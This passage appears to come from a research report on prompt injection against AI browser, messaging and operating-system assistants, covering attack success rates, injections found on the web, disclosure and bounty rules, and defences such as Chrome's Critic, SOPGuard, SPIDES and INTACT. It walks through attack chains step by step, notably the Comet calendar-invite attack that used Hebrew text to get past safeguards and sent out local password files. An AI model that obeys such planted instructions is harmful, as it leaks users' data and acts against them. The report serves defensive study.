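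Whether optimised text is a fair test depends on the attacker. Someone who wants to steal from users of a particular browser can install it, open an account and practise attacks in private. They would have to guess what the victim will ask the assistant to do, while the attacker in *BrowseSafe++* faced the same task every time, so the adapted figures probably overstate how often real attacks succeed. Even so, for a determined attacker, the adapted figures seem much closer to the truth than the fixed ones. The fixed figures are a better guide to a prankster who copies a phrase from a blog.

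Saban is right, though, that when researchers publish a success rate without the attack text, others cannot check the rate or test a newer model. He also found that the same models that resisted attacks in the browser followed hostile instructions in a coding assistant's add-on skills up to 100% of the time, so a good result in one host is weak evidence about another.

### What a 1% success rate means over time

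Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and the attacker can make 100 attempts, each independent of the others. The chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Cutting the success rate to 0.1% raises the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance to about 1,000. This is why Simon Willison calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless" in security. A feature that fails once in 100 uses is a nuisance in most software, but an attacker looks for the failure deliberately and may need only one.

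If the true success rate were 2.6%, Saban's upper limit, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be about 93%.

Real attempts are not independent, and the results in *BrowseSafe++* differ widely from the formula's predictions. If the 64 attempts were independent and each had the same chance of success as the fixed injection, the attacker would succeed on about 27% of tasks with GPT-5.5 and 32% with Kimi K2. The measured rates were 65% and 95%, presumably because the attacker learned from each failure. With Sonnet 5, the formula predicts 73%, but the measured rate was only 31%. Some tasks were probably easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so extra attempts on the hard ones achieved little.

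Repeating the same text also helps an attacker less than the formula suggests. A model that refused a message for a stable reason will usually refuse it again, and the assistant's provider may notice the attempts and block them.

If an attack works on 1% of users and reaches 10,000 of them once each, it will claim about 100 victims on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. A low success rate therefore matters less to an attacker who doesn't care whom they rob.

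The number of attempts depends on the host:

- **Messaging app.** Anyone who can message the user can do so again and again at almost no cost, and each message is an attempt if the assistant reads it. If the assistant also replies to the sender, the attacker can see what went wrong and adjust. The user may notice the strange messages and block the sender.
- **Browser.** The attacker usually has to wait until a user takes the assistant to the right page. A single page can reach many people, though, so there may be few attempts against each user and many overall.
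- **Operating system.** The assistant may read notifications from several apps, which gives a sender several routes to the same person. A calendar invitation can also stay in place and enter the model's context whenever the user asks about that week, but those attempts all use the same text.

None of these studies measured how many hostile texts a typical assistant reads in a month. Without that number, we cannot calculate an ordinary user's risk from an attack's success rate.

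### What strangers have planted on the web

Injections are rare on the open web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. An assistant that opened 1,000 pages at random would have roughly a 1% chance of encountering an injection, harmless or not. But people don't browse at random, and attackers try to put their pages where assistants will look.

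In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Software first looked for typical phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Gemini then judged whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were false alarms, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it.

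Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden text telling an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted better summaries of their pages, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Some tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of injections aimed at stealing data and several that told an assistant to delete the files on the user's computer. It thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work and found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

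The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the rise could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google acknowledges that its search for well-known phrases will miss attackers who avoid them, so its finding that the attacks were unsophisticated is partly a result of how it searched.

Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, concluded in March 2026 from the web traffic it monitors that attackers were "actively" using indirect injection. It described 12 cases and 22 techniques for building or hiding the injected text. One page told assistants to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, another tried to make them buy running shoes, and a third told them to write "cabbage" five million times.

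The most serious case was a page selling fake military glasses, which contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 called it the first real example of its kind but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working AI ad reviewer.

Unit 42 graded each injection by what its writer intended, because it could not see which ones worked. The largest group in its data, 28.6%, only tried to make an assistant produce irrelevant text. Another 14.2% tried to destroy data, which Unit 42 rates as critical. A line on a personal website telling AI assistants to delete their databases therefore counts as critical, even if no assistant that reads the page has a database to delete. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages it found, and its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that detect them.

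Google's and Unit 42's accounts differ mainly in emphasis. Google saw individual site owners running experiments, and several of Unit 42's 12 cases fit that description. The ad-review page is an exception, because its author was running a real scam and had worked hard to hide the text.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler has also documented two criminal campaigns. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service. Both pushed their pages up the search results so that agents were more likely to find them. This can make a rare kind of page common in the results for a particular search.

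Forcepoint, another security company, found ten injections in real use, some aimed at financial fraud and some at stealing keys to online services. Its researcher Mayur Sewani told Infosecurity Magazine (*Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*) that the harm grows with the assistant's privileges, and that a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk. This fits the Washington researchers' finding that the browsers with fewer features were safer.

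Neither Google nor Unit 42 identifies a person who lost money or data because an assistant followed instructions on a web page. This is only weak evidence that there are no victims. Someone whose assistant leaked an address in a web request would see nothing unusual, and a scan of websites cannot detect the leak. The companies that run the assistants could more easily find such cases, because they may have records of what an assistant read and then did.

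### What is known about messaging apps and operating systems

Chen and colleagues built imitation services, including copies of WhatsApp, Telegram, Windows and macOS. They group their main results by type of work, so those results don't include a separate attack success rate for WhatsApp. They report that agents were significantly more vulnerable in communication services, such as Gmail, WhatsApp and Calendar, than in shopping, travel and payment services.

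One attack shows why messages are a good place to hide instructions. An email added an item to the user's to-do list to update the emergency contact, and a Slack message added another to send that contact a deposit. A calendar note asked the assistant to work through the list. Each request looked harmless alone, but carrying them all out sent the deposit to the attacker.

For agents that operate a computer, the same study gives these rates for indirect attacks:

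| Framework and model | Windows | macOS | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 13.9% | 34.6% | 62.2% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 26.7% | 42.9% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 13.0% | 38.8% | 24.8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.7% | 20.4% | 4.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 2.1% | 0.0% | 17.5% |

The attacks, goals and tools differed from column to column, so these results don't rank the hosts by security or show that Windows is the safest. Agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks on Windows than in most other settings, and an agent that cannot navigate a system may fail at the attacker's task too. The study did not test Siri, Gemini on Android or Copilot Actions, which have approval steps and permissions that the tested agents lacked.

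There is much less evidence on the products themselves. SafeBreach and Imperva gave no success rates, RSAC tested Apple's on-device model rather than Siri, and OpenClaw's advisories list flaws, not attacks.

Attacks are also harder to monitor outside the public web. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login, so Google's search left out most social media, which Google plans to study separately. Private messages, calendar invitations and notifications do not appear in such an archive. Telegram and Slack could search the messages on their own servers for injections, but WhatsApp cannot do this for personal chats because they are end-to-end encrypted.

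## Which defences work for which kind of host?

Developers can train a model to refuse hostile instructions, or they can write ordinary software that limits what the assistant may do if the model follows one. How much training helps depends on the model and on how long the attacker keeps trying. Software limits apply whatever the model outputs, but they cover only what the developers thought to include and may remove features users want.

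### Defences that depend on a model

Training has made some models very resistant to ready-made attacks, but attackers who could revise their text still succeeded on 31% of tasks against the most resistant model in the *BrowseSafe++* tests. Classifiers have also had mixed results. Google's improved classifier stopped SafeBreach's notification attacks, but Google's detection missed the calendar instructions that Miggo published two months later.

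*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google also uses a second model to check the first. The planner, a Gemini model, reads pages and proposes each action. Before Chrome carries out an action, a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, judges whether the action serves the user's request. The Critic receives a description of the action but not the page, so a hostile page cannot give it instructions directly. If the Critic rejects an action, the planner receives feedback and tries again, and control can return to the user after repeated failures.

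Suppose the user asks for a T-shirt, and hidden text on the shop's page tells the planner to open the user's webmail. Opening webmail has nothing to do with T-shirts, so the Critic should veto it. If the hidden text instead promotes a particular T-shirt, adding that shirt to the basket fits the request, so the Critic is unlikely to veto it. Zenity's intent collision works by making a hostile step look like part of the user's task. Parker gives no figures for how often the Critic catches attacks.

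Model-based defences work for every kind of host because they need only text or a proposed action to check. They are the main protection against an attacker who only wants to mislead the user, as with Gemini's fake WhatsApp message, because there is no action for a rule to block.

### PleaseFix and the bar on local files

PleaseFix is Zenity Labs' name for a family of flaws in agentic browsers. In one of them, a calendar invitation led Perplexity's Comet to read files on the user's computer and send their contents to an attacker. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes the steps:

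1. The attacker sends an invitation to a job interview. Ordinary details fill the top of the description, and the attacker's instructions follow a long run of blank lines.
2. The user asks Comet to accept the meeting.
3. Comet reads the whole description. Some of the text imitates a button, and some imitates the reminders that Comet's own software gives the model. The model follows them to the attacker's website.
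4. The website presents the next steps as a treasure hunt, written in Hebrew because Zenity found that another language got past the safeguards more easily. A button there leads to the files on the computer.
5. Comet searches the folders, opens a file of passwords, and loads an address on the attacker's server that contains what it read.

Asking Comet to summarise the event or help prepare for it would also start the attack, according to TechRadar's *The attack requires no exploit, no user clicks, and no explicit request*. In one version, Comet warned the user only after it had sent the data. In another, it worked in the background and gave no warning.

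Any browser can open local files through addresses that begin with file://, which is normally safe because the user chooses to open them. Comet's agent could open them too, so a model that was reading a stranger's text now made that choice.

Perplexity's repair changed the browser's code so that the agent cannot open file addresses, although the user still can. Zenity Labs calls this a "hard boundary" because no prompt can change it. Perplexity also made Comet stricter about asking for confirmation, which Zenity Labs calls a soft boundary.

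The first version of the hard boundary had a gap. Zenity reported the flaw on 22 October 2025 and on 23 January 2026 received a patch to test. Four days later, it told Perplexity that the agent could still reach the files if the address began with a command to show a page's source code. Perplexity issued another patch, and on 13 February, 114 days after the original report, Zenity confirmed that it worked. A fixed rule therefore needs the same adversarial testing as a model, but once it covers every form of address, attackers can't get around it by rewording the attack.

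The repair left several things outside the rule:

- **The way in.** Comet can still read a hostile invitation and obey it. The Decoder reports that emails, documents, websites and uploaded files can carry the same kind of attack.
- **Online accounts.** In a companion attack, Comet took over the user's account with 1Password, a password manager. It could steal every password, change the master password and take the secret key for recovering the account, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*.
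- **The way out.** A bar on file addresses does not stop the agent from putting private data into a web address.
- **Programs on the same computer.** Comet reached Ollama and Open WebUI through localhost, which is not a file address.

Perplexity could block file addresses outright because few people need a browser agent to open them, but it could not block Gmail, since handling email is much of what people want from an agent. For websites, a useful rule has to depend on the task.

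### Chrome's limits on where an agent may read and write

Parker describes a design in which Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each task. The agent may read pages from the read-only set, and may read, click and type on pages from the read-writable set.

If a user asks the assistant to put a recipe's ingredients in a supermarket basket, the recipe site belongs in the read-only set and the supermarket in the read-writable one. A hostile comment under the recipe could cause the planner to try to open the user's webmail, which is in neither set. Chrome should refuse unless its gating function, which decides which sites are relevant to the task, adds the webmail site.

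Chrome also does not show the model frames from unrelated sites, so an advertisement in a frame cannot give it instructions. When the model writes a web address itself, fixed code allows only known, public addresses. This should prevent the last step of the PleaseFix attack, in which the agent made up an address containing the stolen data.

Chrome's design is looser than the rule Trail of Bits proposed, which would stop an agent from sending any more requests once it had read several sites. Chrome's design allows the shopping trip, but it also allows leaks between sites that both belong to the task, such as the user's email and a forum when the agent reads the email to write a forum post. Ordinary software enforces the sets, but a variant of the Critic judges whether a new site is relevant, so a model still decides which sites the fixed rule allows.

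Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set, which limited where the agent could act but not what it could read. That probably explains why Gemini in Chrome read a frame from another site when the Washington researchers tested it a few weeks later. In August 2026, Berschadski again described limiting the agent to relevant sites (*Future Mode Part 2*) but did not say whether Chrome now tracks both sets.

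Zenity's tests that summer had mixed results. According to SC Media, the researchers could not get Gemini to interfere with local files, and they got it to open a malicious address only by having it assemble the address from pieces. However, Gemini deleted cloud servers in the same research.

### Keeping track of where data came from

Chrome's sets govern sites, whereas SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into the open-source browser BrowserOS, tracks data. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin and passes the label on to whatever the agent writes using that data. If the agent tries to write into a page with a different origin, SOPGuard stops and asks the user. In the researchers' tests, violations fell to zero and the browser ran 2% to 6% slower.

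The zero presumably comes from counting a transfer as prevented once SOPGuard stops to ask the user about it, even though the user could approve it and let the data through. SOPGuard also does not intervene when the private data and the attacker are on the same site. For example, an injected instruction could make an agent post the user's shop account details in a public comment on that shop's site.

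In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 28 linked imitation websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. When they assumed the worst about the model, letting the attacker choose its output whenever it had read untrusted text, between 53% and 73% of the attacks got past SOPGuard.

The SPIDES system labels parts of a page. A shop's page may contain the shop's price, a stranger's review and the user's saved card number. SPIDES shows the model the price and replaces the review and the card number with placeholders. The model can have a separate model without tools process the hidden text, or it can open a placeholder itself. After it opens the review, it needs the user's approval for clicks and forms on trusted sites. After it opens the card number, it can send data only to sites with permission to see that number.

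SPIDES blocked all the attacks and completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. The researchers designed the websites as well as the defence, and they labelled every part of every page correctly. On the real web, each user would have to list the sites they trust, and the owners of those sites would have to add the labels. SPIDES treats an unlabelled part of a trusted site as trustworthy and public, so if a trusted shop doesn't label its reviews, SPIDES would treat a hostile review as if the shop had written it.

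### Planning one page element at a time

In October 2026, Umar Iqbal of Washington University in St. Louis proposed a defence that needs no help from website owners. It relies on limits that browsers already enforce on page elements. A link can open another page and a form can send what the user typed, but a paragraph can do neither. An agent that reads the page as one block of text loses this distinction, so instructions in a paragraph can lead it to click a link elsewhere.

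Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, restores the distinction with a system called INTACT:

1. As the page loads, the software records which party's script created or changed each element. It also records what a user could do with the element, such as click it or type in it.
2. The software narrows the page to the part the task needs, and the model goes through that part one element at a time. For each element, the model receives the user's request, that element's own text and code, and a log of earlier steps that leaves out other elements' text. It decides whether to click, type, select or do nothing.
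3. Ordinary software carries out the plan. It rejects any step that the element does not allow, such as a click on a paragraph, and asks the user before acting on a third party's element.

In one of Iqbal's examples, a website compares insurance quotes and the user asks for insurer A's. An attacker's note on the page tells AI assistants to open insurer B's quote. A conventional planner, which read the whole page at once, opened insurer B's. INTACT's model also read the note, but when it did, it could only decide what to do with the note itself, which had nothing to click, so it went on to open insurer A's quote.

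Iqbal collected 1,270 real home pages in September 2026 to check how well browsers identify third-party content. The browser's own labels missed 58.7% of it, mostly because a script from another company can write directly into a site's page. Chrome's check has the same gap. Chrome's design hides an advertiser's frame, but text that an advertiser's script writes into the page carries the site's own origin and passes.

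He then planted one attack on each of 1,091 pages and told the model to obey injected instructions, so the test would measure what a fooled agent could do.

| | Conventional planner | INTACT |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that got into the plan | 797 (73.1%) | 140 (12.8%), all held for the user's approval |
| Copied page data into the attacker's field | 345 of 546 | 0 of 546 |
| Plans judged appropriate for the task | 59.3% | 56.2% |
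| Plans judged inappropriate | 4.9% | 10.0% |
| Median time to plan | 2.5 seconds | 83.2 seconds |
| Median cost to plan | $0.0021 | $0.0045 |

Most of the 140 attacks led the model to click an attacker-added "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form. INTACT would ask the user before allowing that click, so its protection there depends on the user's answer.

Iqbal reports that INTACT disrupted only 3.7% of tasks, those where only the conventional plan was judged appropriate. The true rate is probably higher, because the same model made and judged the plans, it gave no verdict on about a third of them, and nobody carried them out. INTACT's planner also cannot compare values across elements, so it cannot pick the cheapest of ten flights.

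Most of the delay comes from deciding on elements one after another. Iqbal estimates that running the calls in parallel would cut the median to 12.5 seconds, but he has not built this version.

INTACT treats whatever the website's own server delivers as trusted, and that may include comments written by users. It might therefore treat a link in a hostile Reddit comment as Reddit's own and not ask before clicking it. The tests covered only attacks on single pages, not attacks that lead an agent from one site to another. INTACT does not yet track text that browser extensions add, and a page's scripts could tamper with INTACT's records.

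### What asking the user costs

SOPGuard, SPIDES, INTACT and Chrome all ask the user when their rules cannot settle a case. Chrome's agent must get confirmation before it visits a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases, payments and messages. The site list is a fixed rule, but pausing before a purchase depends on something recognising that the next click is a purchase.

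Products differ in how often they ask the user for approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) contrasts ChatGPT Agent, which stopped for approval before sensitive operations, with Comet, which continued on its own once started. Iqbal recounts a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, it entered the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds. The Critic would not have exposed the fraud, because it checks whether an action serves the user's request, and the user had asked for a purchase. A confirmation showing the shop's web address might have exposed it, if the user had looked at the address.

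Frequent questions make an agent much less useful. By Iqbal's count, INTACT would have interrupted 112 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks. In 58 of them, the question concerned a cookie-consent dialog or similar, and in 22 it concerned the site's own content on a differently named address. So about seven in ten interruptions would have been about something with little bearing on the user's safety. A person who has approved many of these may approve the attacker's "Continue" button as well.

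Iqbal counted an agent's requests but did not test them on people, and there is little direct evidence on whether users read them. Weizman's account of developers who confirm trust in every project is discouraging, and SafeBreach showed that the requests themselves can mislead users.

In a user study listed by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, researchers examined the factors behind people's permission decisions and trained a model to predict what a user would allow. They consider conventional permission systems inadequate for agents. Relying on these predictions could spare people many permission prompts, but the decision would again rest with a model, with the weaknesses that led developers to ask the user in the first place.

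### Giving the assistant less to lose

Reducing an assistant's privileges can limit an attack even if nobody recognises it. If the agent browses logged out, an injected instruction cannot make it read the user's email or post in their name. However, the agent also cannot do anything that needs an account, so the user may have to finish a purchase by hand. Logging out does not protect files, programs on the same computer or anything the user has typed into the chat.

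Giving the assistant a separate account with few rights is a compromise between usefulness and safety. Windows gives Copilot Actions its own account, and an OpenClaw owner can give the assistant its own phone number and email address and share only a few folders or one calendar. The assistant can then do useful work with what it has, and an attacker who hijacks it can reach only that. The owner has to set this up and keep the assistant's access narrow.

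Company controls may sound similar but protect less. Berschadski writes that if an employee lacks permission to export certain data, so do their agents. This stops an agent from exceeding the employee's rights, but a prompt injection can still make the agent use any of them. Google's paid business version of Chrome adds software that inspects the data an agent moves and blocks some transfers, which would help more.

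Websites could also give agents fewer rights than human visitors, but they would first have to recognise the agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* notes that Amazon threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself as an agent.

Action logs help after an attack. Chrome shows a work log while the agent is running, and the user can pause the task or take over. Its browsing history also marks pages that the agent opened in the background. Zenity found that it could fill the history of every browser it tested with embarrassing pages, so these marks might help users recognise visits they never made.

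A log is a poor way to stop an attack in progress. Zenity's demonstration of Comet taking over a computer lasted about five seconds, according to SC Media, and few people watch a task they have delegated.

### Who can apply each defence

The table shows who can put each defence in place. "Host's owner only" means that neither the user nor an outside assistant's developer can do it.

| Defence | Messaging app | Browser | Operating system |
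|---|---|---|---|
| Training, classifiers, a second model | Assistant's provider | Assistant's provider | Assistant's provider |
| Checking who gave an order | Assistant's developer | Maker of the browser or extension; host's owner only against interference by other extensions | Host's owner only, for notifications |
| Barring a kind of address or command | Assistant's developer | Maker of the browser or extension | Host's owner only, for actions in other apps |
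| Limiting sites or apps for each task | Assistant's developer, for tools behind the chat | Browser's maker; an extension can limit only itself | Host's owner only |
| Tracking where data came from | Assistant's developer | Maker of the browser or agent; SPIDES also needs website owners | Host's owner only, across apps |
| Turning off link previews | Assistant's developer if the platform allows it; otherwise host's owner only | Does not apply | Does not apply |
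| Asking for confirmation | Assistant's developer | Maker of the browser or extension | Host's owner only, for questions that apps cannot skip |
| Logged-out use or a separate account | User | User | User on a computer; mostly host's owner only on a phone |
| Log of actions | Assistant's developer | Maker of the browser or extension | Host's owner only, across apps |

In messaging apps, two simple fixed rules provide much of the protection. The assistant accepts orders only from permanent account IDs, and it posts answers without link previews. These rules do not help when the owner forwards a hostile message, so low privileges are the most useful addition for a program like OpenClaw.

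Browsers have the widest choice of fixed rules, because they already record where pages come from. An operating system could offer as many, but outside developers cannot add them. If the European measures on Android stand, developers of rival assistants will be able to train their own models and ask users to confirm actions, but they will still depend on Google to limit what a hijacked assistant can do in other apps.

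### Are browser agents ready for the public?

Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise people to avoid agentic browsers for now. The research firm Gartner warned against them in December 2025, and SC Media concluded after Zenity's presentation that using any of them is probably unwise. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no published safety tests of Comet as an agent and no outside testing, although it gave Comet its highest autonomy rating.

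The critics' evidence is limited. Xataka's *Los navegadores de IA llegaron con la promesa de cambiarlo todo* points out that the Washington study tested particular versions at one time and attacked no real services. No one has shown that many users have lost money or data through such attacks.

Google argues for releasing agents even though it accepts that prompt injection is an open problem. Parker says several layers of defence should make attacks difficult and costly. He argues that Google needs to see how the limits affect real tasks before it can balance security against inconvenience, so it started with a simpler version and planned to tune it. Chrome's automatic updates get fixes to users quickly, and Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaching the agent's boundaries. Berschadski adds that the agent asks for approval before finalising a contract, submitting a payment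 or sending a mass email.

This argument depends on the maker repairing flaws quickly while the public uses the product, and makers' records vary. SC Media reports that Google was the only one of five companies to fix everything Zenity had reported. The others said they could not reproduce some flaws, already knew of them or did not think them worth fixing. Perplexity took the file-reading flaw seriously and chose a strong repair, but Comet's users were exposed to it for almost four months after Zenity's report.

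Staged release is easier to justify when the early stages limit what the agent can reach, as they did with Microsoft's Copilot Actions. An early version with full access to the user's accounts exposes its first users to the greatest harm while the safeguards are least tested.

The accounts also hold much of the commercial value. Berschadski suggests that a recruiter's agent could scan public profiles on networking sites and create candidate files in the company's applicant system. Candidates write those profiles, and the agent would read them while it has the recruiter's access to every other candidate's file.

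## How do researchers test and report these flaws, and who accepts them?

Google's argument for releasing browser agents early depends on fixing flaws quickly, and many fixes begin when an outside researcher reports a flaw. The researcher has to work out which company can fix the flaw, then convince that company that it is real and their responsibility. Both tasks are harder with assistants than with most software, because an attack may pass through several companies' products and the model may behave differently when the company repeats the test.

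### One attack, several owners

In the link-preview theft, a hostile web page gets a model to put private data in a link, OpenClaw posts the link on Telegram, and Telegram's servers request it to make a preview. The model's provider could train the model to refuse, OpenClaw's developers could turn previews off, and Telegram could change how it makes them. Each could also reply that its product worked as intended and that someone else should act.

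Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws, but these tend to cover only the company's own products. In its rules for Copilot, Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic excludes systems that a supplier runs, even at an Anthropic web address, and asks researchers to follow the supplier's rules.

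ShadowPrompt, an attack that let any website give instructions to Claude's Chrome extension, involved such a system, the puzzle component from Arkose Labs. According to Koi's *ShadowPrompt*, Koi confirmed on 18 January 2026 that Anthropic's fix to the extension worked, and Anthropic closed the report on 27 January. Anthropic reopened it two days later because people with older versions of the extension would be exposed until Arkose fixed the component.

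The component stayed vulnerable for 55 days after Koi first reported the attack, mostly because Koi didn't tell Arkose about it for the first 39 days. Arkose and the company that received the first report both acted fairly quickly once they were told.

### How companies responded

Most of these dates and reasons come from the researchers. The companies might describe the same events differently.

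| Finding | Reported | Response | Reason or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBreach: Gemini obeys hostile notifications | 17 August 2025 | Google accepted the report | Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that its improved classifier stopped the attacks |
| LayerX: six assistants copy login details during a rigged game | October 2025 to January 2026 | OpenAI fixed Atlas; Anthropic tried to fix its extension; Perplexity closed the report; Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not reply | LayerX says Anthropic's patch failed |
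| Zenity: Comet reads local files | 22 October 2025 | Perplexity accepted the report | Zenity confirmed the final fix on 13 February 2026 |
| Roesner and Kohlbrenner: assistants carry data between sites | Early 2026 | Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged; OpenAI and Perplexity declined; Anthropic and Firefox did not reply | OpenAI: no end-to-end prompt injection attack |
| Forever Security: a local file reads the rest of the disk | July 2026 | Anthropic and Microsoft declined; OpenAI had not replied by 29 October | The developer had trusted the project folder |
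| Forever Security: a page runs a command through Cursor | 10 September 2026 | Cursor never replied | Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October |
| Zenity: more than 20 issues in five companies' products | By August 2026 | Google fixed everything; the other four did not | They could not reproduce some flaws, already knew of others, or did not think them worth fixing |

Accounts of the Washington study differ on Firefox's response. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's project page lists Firefox both among those who declined and among those who did not reply. Their paper lists Firefox, Anthropic and Perplexity among those who did not reply. A later University of Washington account lists Perplexity and OpenAI as declining, and Anthropic and Firefox as not responding. Perplexity probably answered after the paper was finished, and the project page seems to list Firefox by mistake in place of Perplexity among those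 who declined.

#### "No end-to-end attack"

OpenAI declined the Washington report because it did not contain a full prompt injection attack. The researchers had stolen harmless test data through Atlas, but with a simplified injection. OpenAI's reason is understandable, because almost any feature of an agent is dangerous if an attacker already controls the model, and a company that accepted reports that assumed this would receive a great many.

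Roesner and Kohlbrenner reply that it is safe to assume some injections will succeed. Researchers regularly publish new ones for all these products, and OpenAI accepts that models will never resist every one. They argue that a browser should therefore keep sites isolated from each other even when the model fails. Zenity's demonstration in August 2026 supports their view, because its hidden instructions led Atlas to message every contact in a WhatsApp account. Companies may reasonably require a complete attack before they pay a researcher, but they shouldn't wait for one before repairing a flaw.

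#### "The user trusted the folder"

The reason Anthropic and Microsoft gave Forever has some merit, because a trusted project can usually run its own code on the developer's computer anyway. But Claude Desktop and VS Code still tried to confine a page to its project folder after the developer had trusted the project. Their makers evidently thought such pages needed limits, and Forever's attack got past those limits.

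According to Help Net Security, Anthropic declined the report that Forever filed on 23 July but accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed the following day. If both reports described the same flaw, the trusted folder cannot have been a sufficient reason to decline. Noma may have shown something that Forever did not, but neither the reports nor Anthropic's assessment of them is public.

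#### How long researchers wait

Researchers normally give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. Meta by default allows 90 days for flaws it finds in another party's code, and may extend this if that party's release cycle is longer. Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every company more than 60 days. SafeBreach published its notification attacks 290 days after reporting them, although Google had confirmed its fix after 89 days.

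Forever described the file attack while VS Code and Codex were still vulnerable. OpenAI had received the report 94 days before 29 October. Publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but this disclosure also gave developers a reason to inspect the projects they had trusted. GitHub fixed the false address bar in Copilot before Forever reported it.

Disclosure can also break down before any dates are set, as it did when browser makers declined to coordinate with Trail of Bits.

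### What the bounty rules cover

The five largest companies in these cases treat prompt injection differently.

| Company | What can qualify | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An outsider's text that makes a user's agent leak data or do something harmful | It must work at least 50% of the time; no jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code, with a working demonstration | No problems with model content or responses |
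| Google | Indirect injection that causes a harmful action or steals data | The reward depends on the product and the harm |
| Microsoft | Injection with an effect on security | It must affect someone other than the attacker |
| Meta | Privacy or security flaws in its models; attacks on the isolated servers behind Private Processing | No attacks on the servers' hardware or firmware |

OpenAI (2026) announced its rules on 25 March, after the Washington researchers had sent in their report. The 50% threshold gives OpenAI's staff a good chance of reproducing an attack, but it excludes some serious attacks that succeed less often, such as on 40% of attempts. OpenAI may still reward reports outside its listed categories if they show a direct path to harm and a specific remedy.

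The threshold is also hard to check with a handful of attempts, and the announcement does not specify how many to make. If an attack works half the time, a researcher who tries it ten times will see fewer than five successes in about 38% of cases. An attack that works only 30% of the time will succeed five or more times out of ten in about 15% of cases.

Anthropic does not mention prompt injection in the bounty rules it published on 7 May 2026. The rules exclude "issues related to model content and responses", which could be read to cover an assistant that follows instructions on a hostile page. Its separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* covers universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to break its rules whatever the request. A researcher who hijacks Claude's browser extension with text on a page therefore has no obvious programme to report to. Anthropic seems to act on more reports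 than its rules cover, though, since it tried to fix the flaw LayerX reported.

OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two examples of attacks that qualify for a reward from Google. One is an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other is an injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. These closely match what SafeBreach and Miggo did with Gemini. According to SecurityWeek, basic rewards are up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product and up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data.

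Microsoft excludes injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker, such as when a user talks Copilot into a silly answer. An email from a stranger that makes Copilot leak a colleague's files does qualify, and Microsoft rates the severity of qualifying injections by the harm they cause. It tends not to pay for reports of flaws in categories for which it is already seeking a broad fix.

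Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude Code, its coding assistant. It is working on a general fix for attacks that run commands without the user's approval, and it will probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix covers them. A company has good reason not to pay repeatedly for reports of the same underlying mistake. But researchers may reasonably object that a flaw reported as a duplicate may still be unfixed, and that outsiders can't see how long it has been open because the first report is usually private.

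Meta's *Payout guidelines* offer much larger sums for attacks on its isolated servers, up to $300,000 for running code on them and up to $150,000 for leaking data. For its language models, Meta asks for demonstrated privacy or security problems, such as extracting training data. The larger rewards make sense because a single flaw in those servers could expose many people's messages, while a prompt injection usually has to succeed against one assistant at a time.

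### What counts as a flaw in OpenClaw

OpenClaw's maintainers have to decide which problems are theirs when the owner chooses the model, the permissions and the people who may write to the assistant. They use what they call a trusted-operator model, which they restate in many advisories. As the Slack advisory published by OSV puts it, the project trusts three things by default:

- operators who have authenticated to the gateway
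- plugins that the owner has installed
- features that are meant to run commands on the owner's computer

A report is valid if it shows that someone crossed a separate boundary, such as an approval step, an allowlist, a sandbox or a login. The display-name flaw and the stolen gateway token both qualified because an outsider got past a boundary, the allowlist in the first case and the login in the second. A person who already holds the owner's token and uses it to run commands has not found a flaw.

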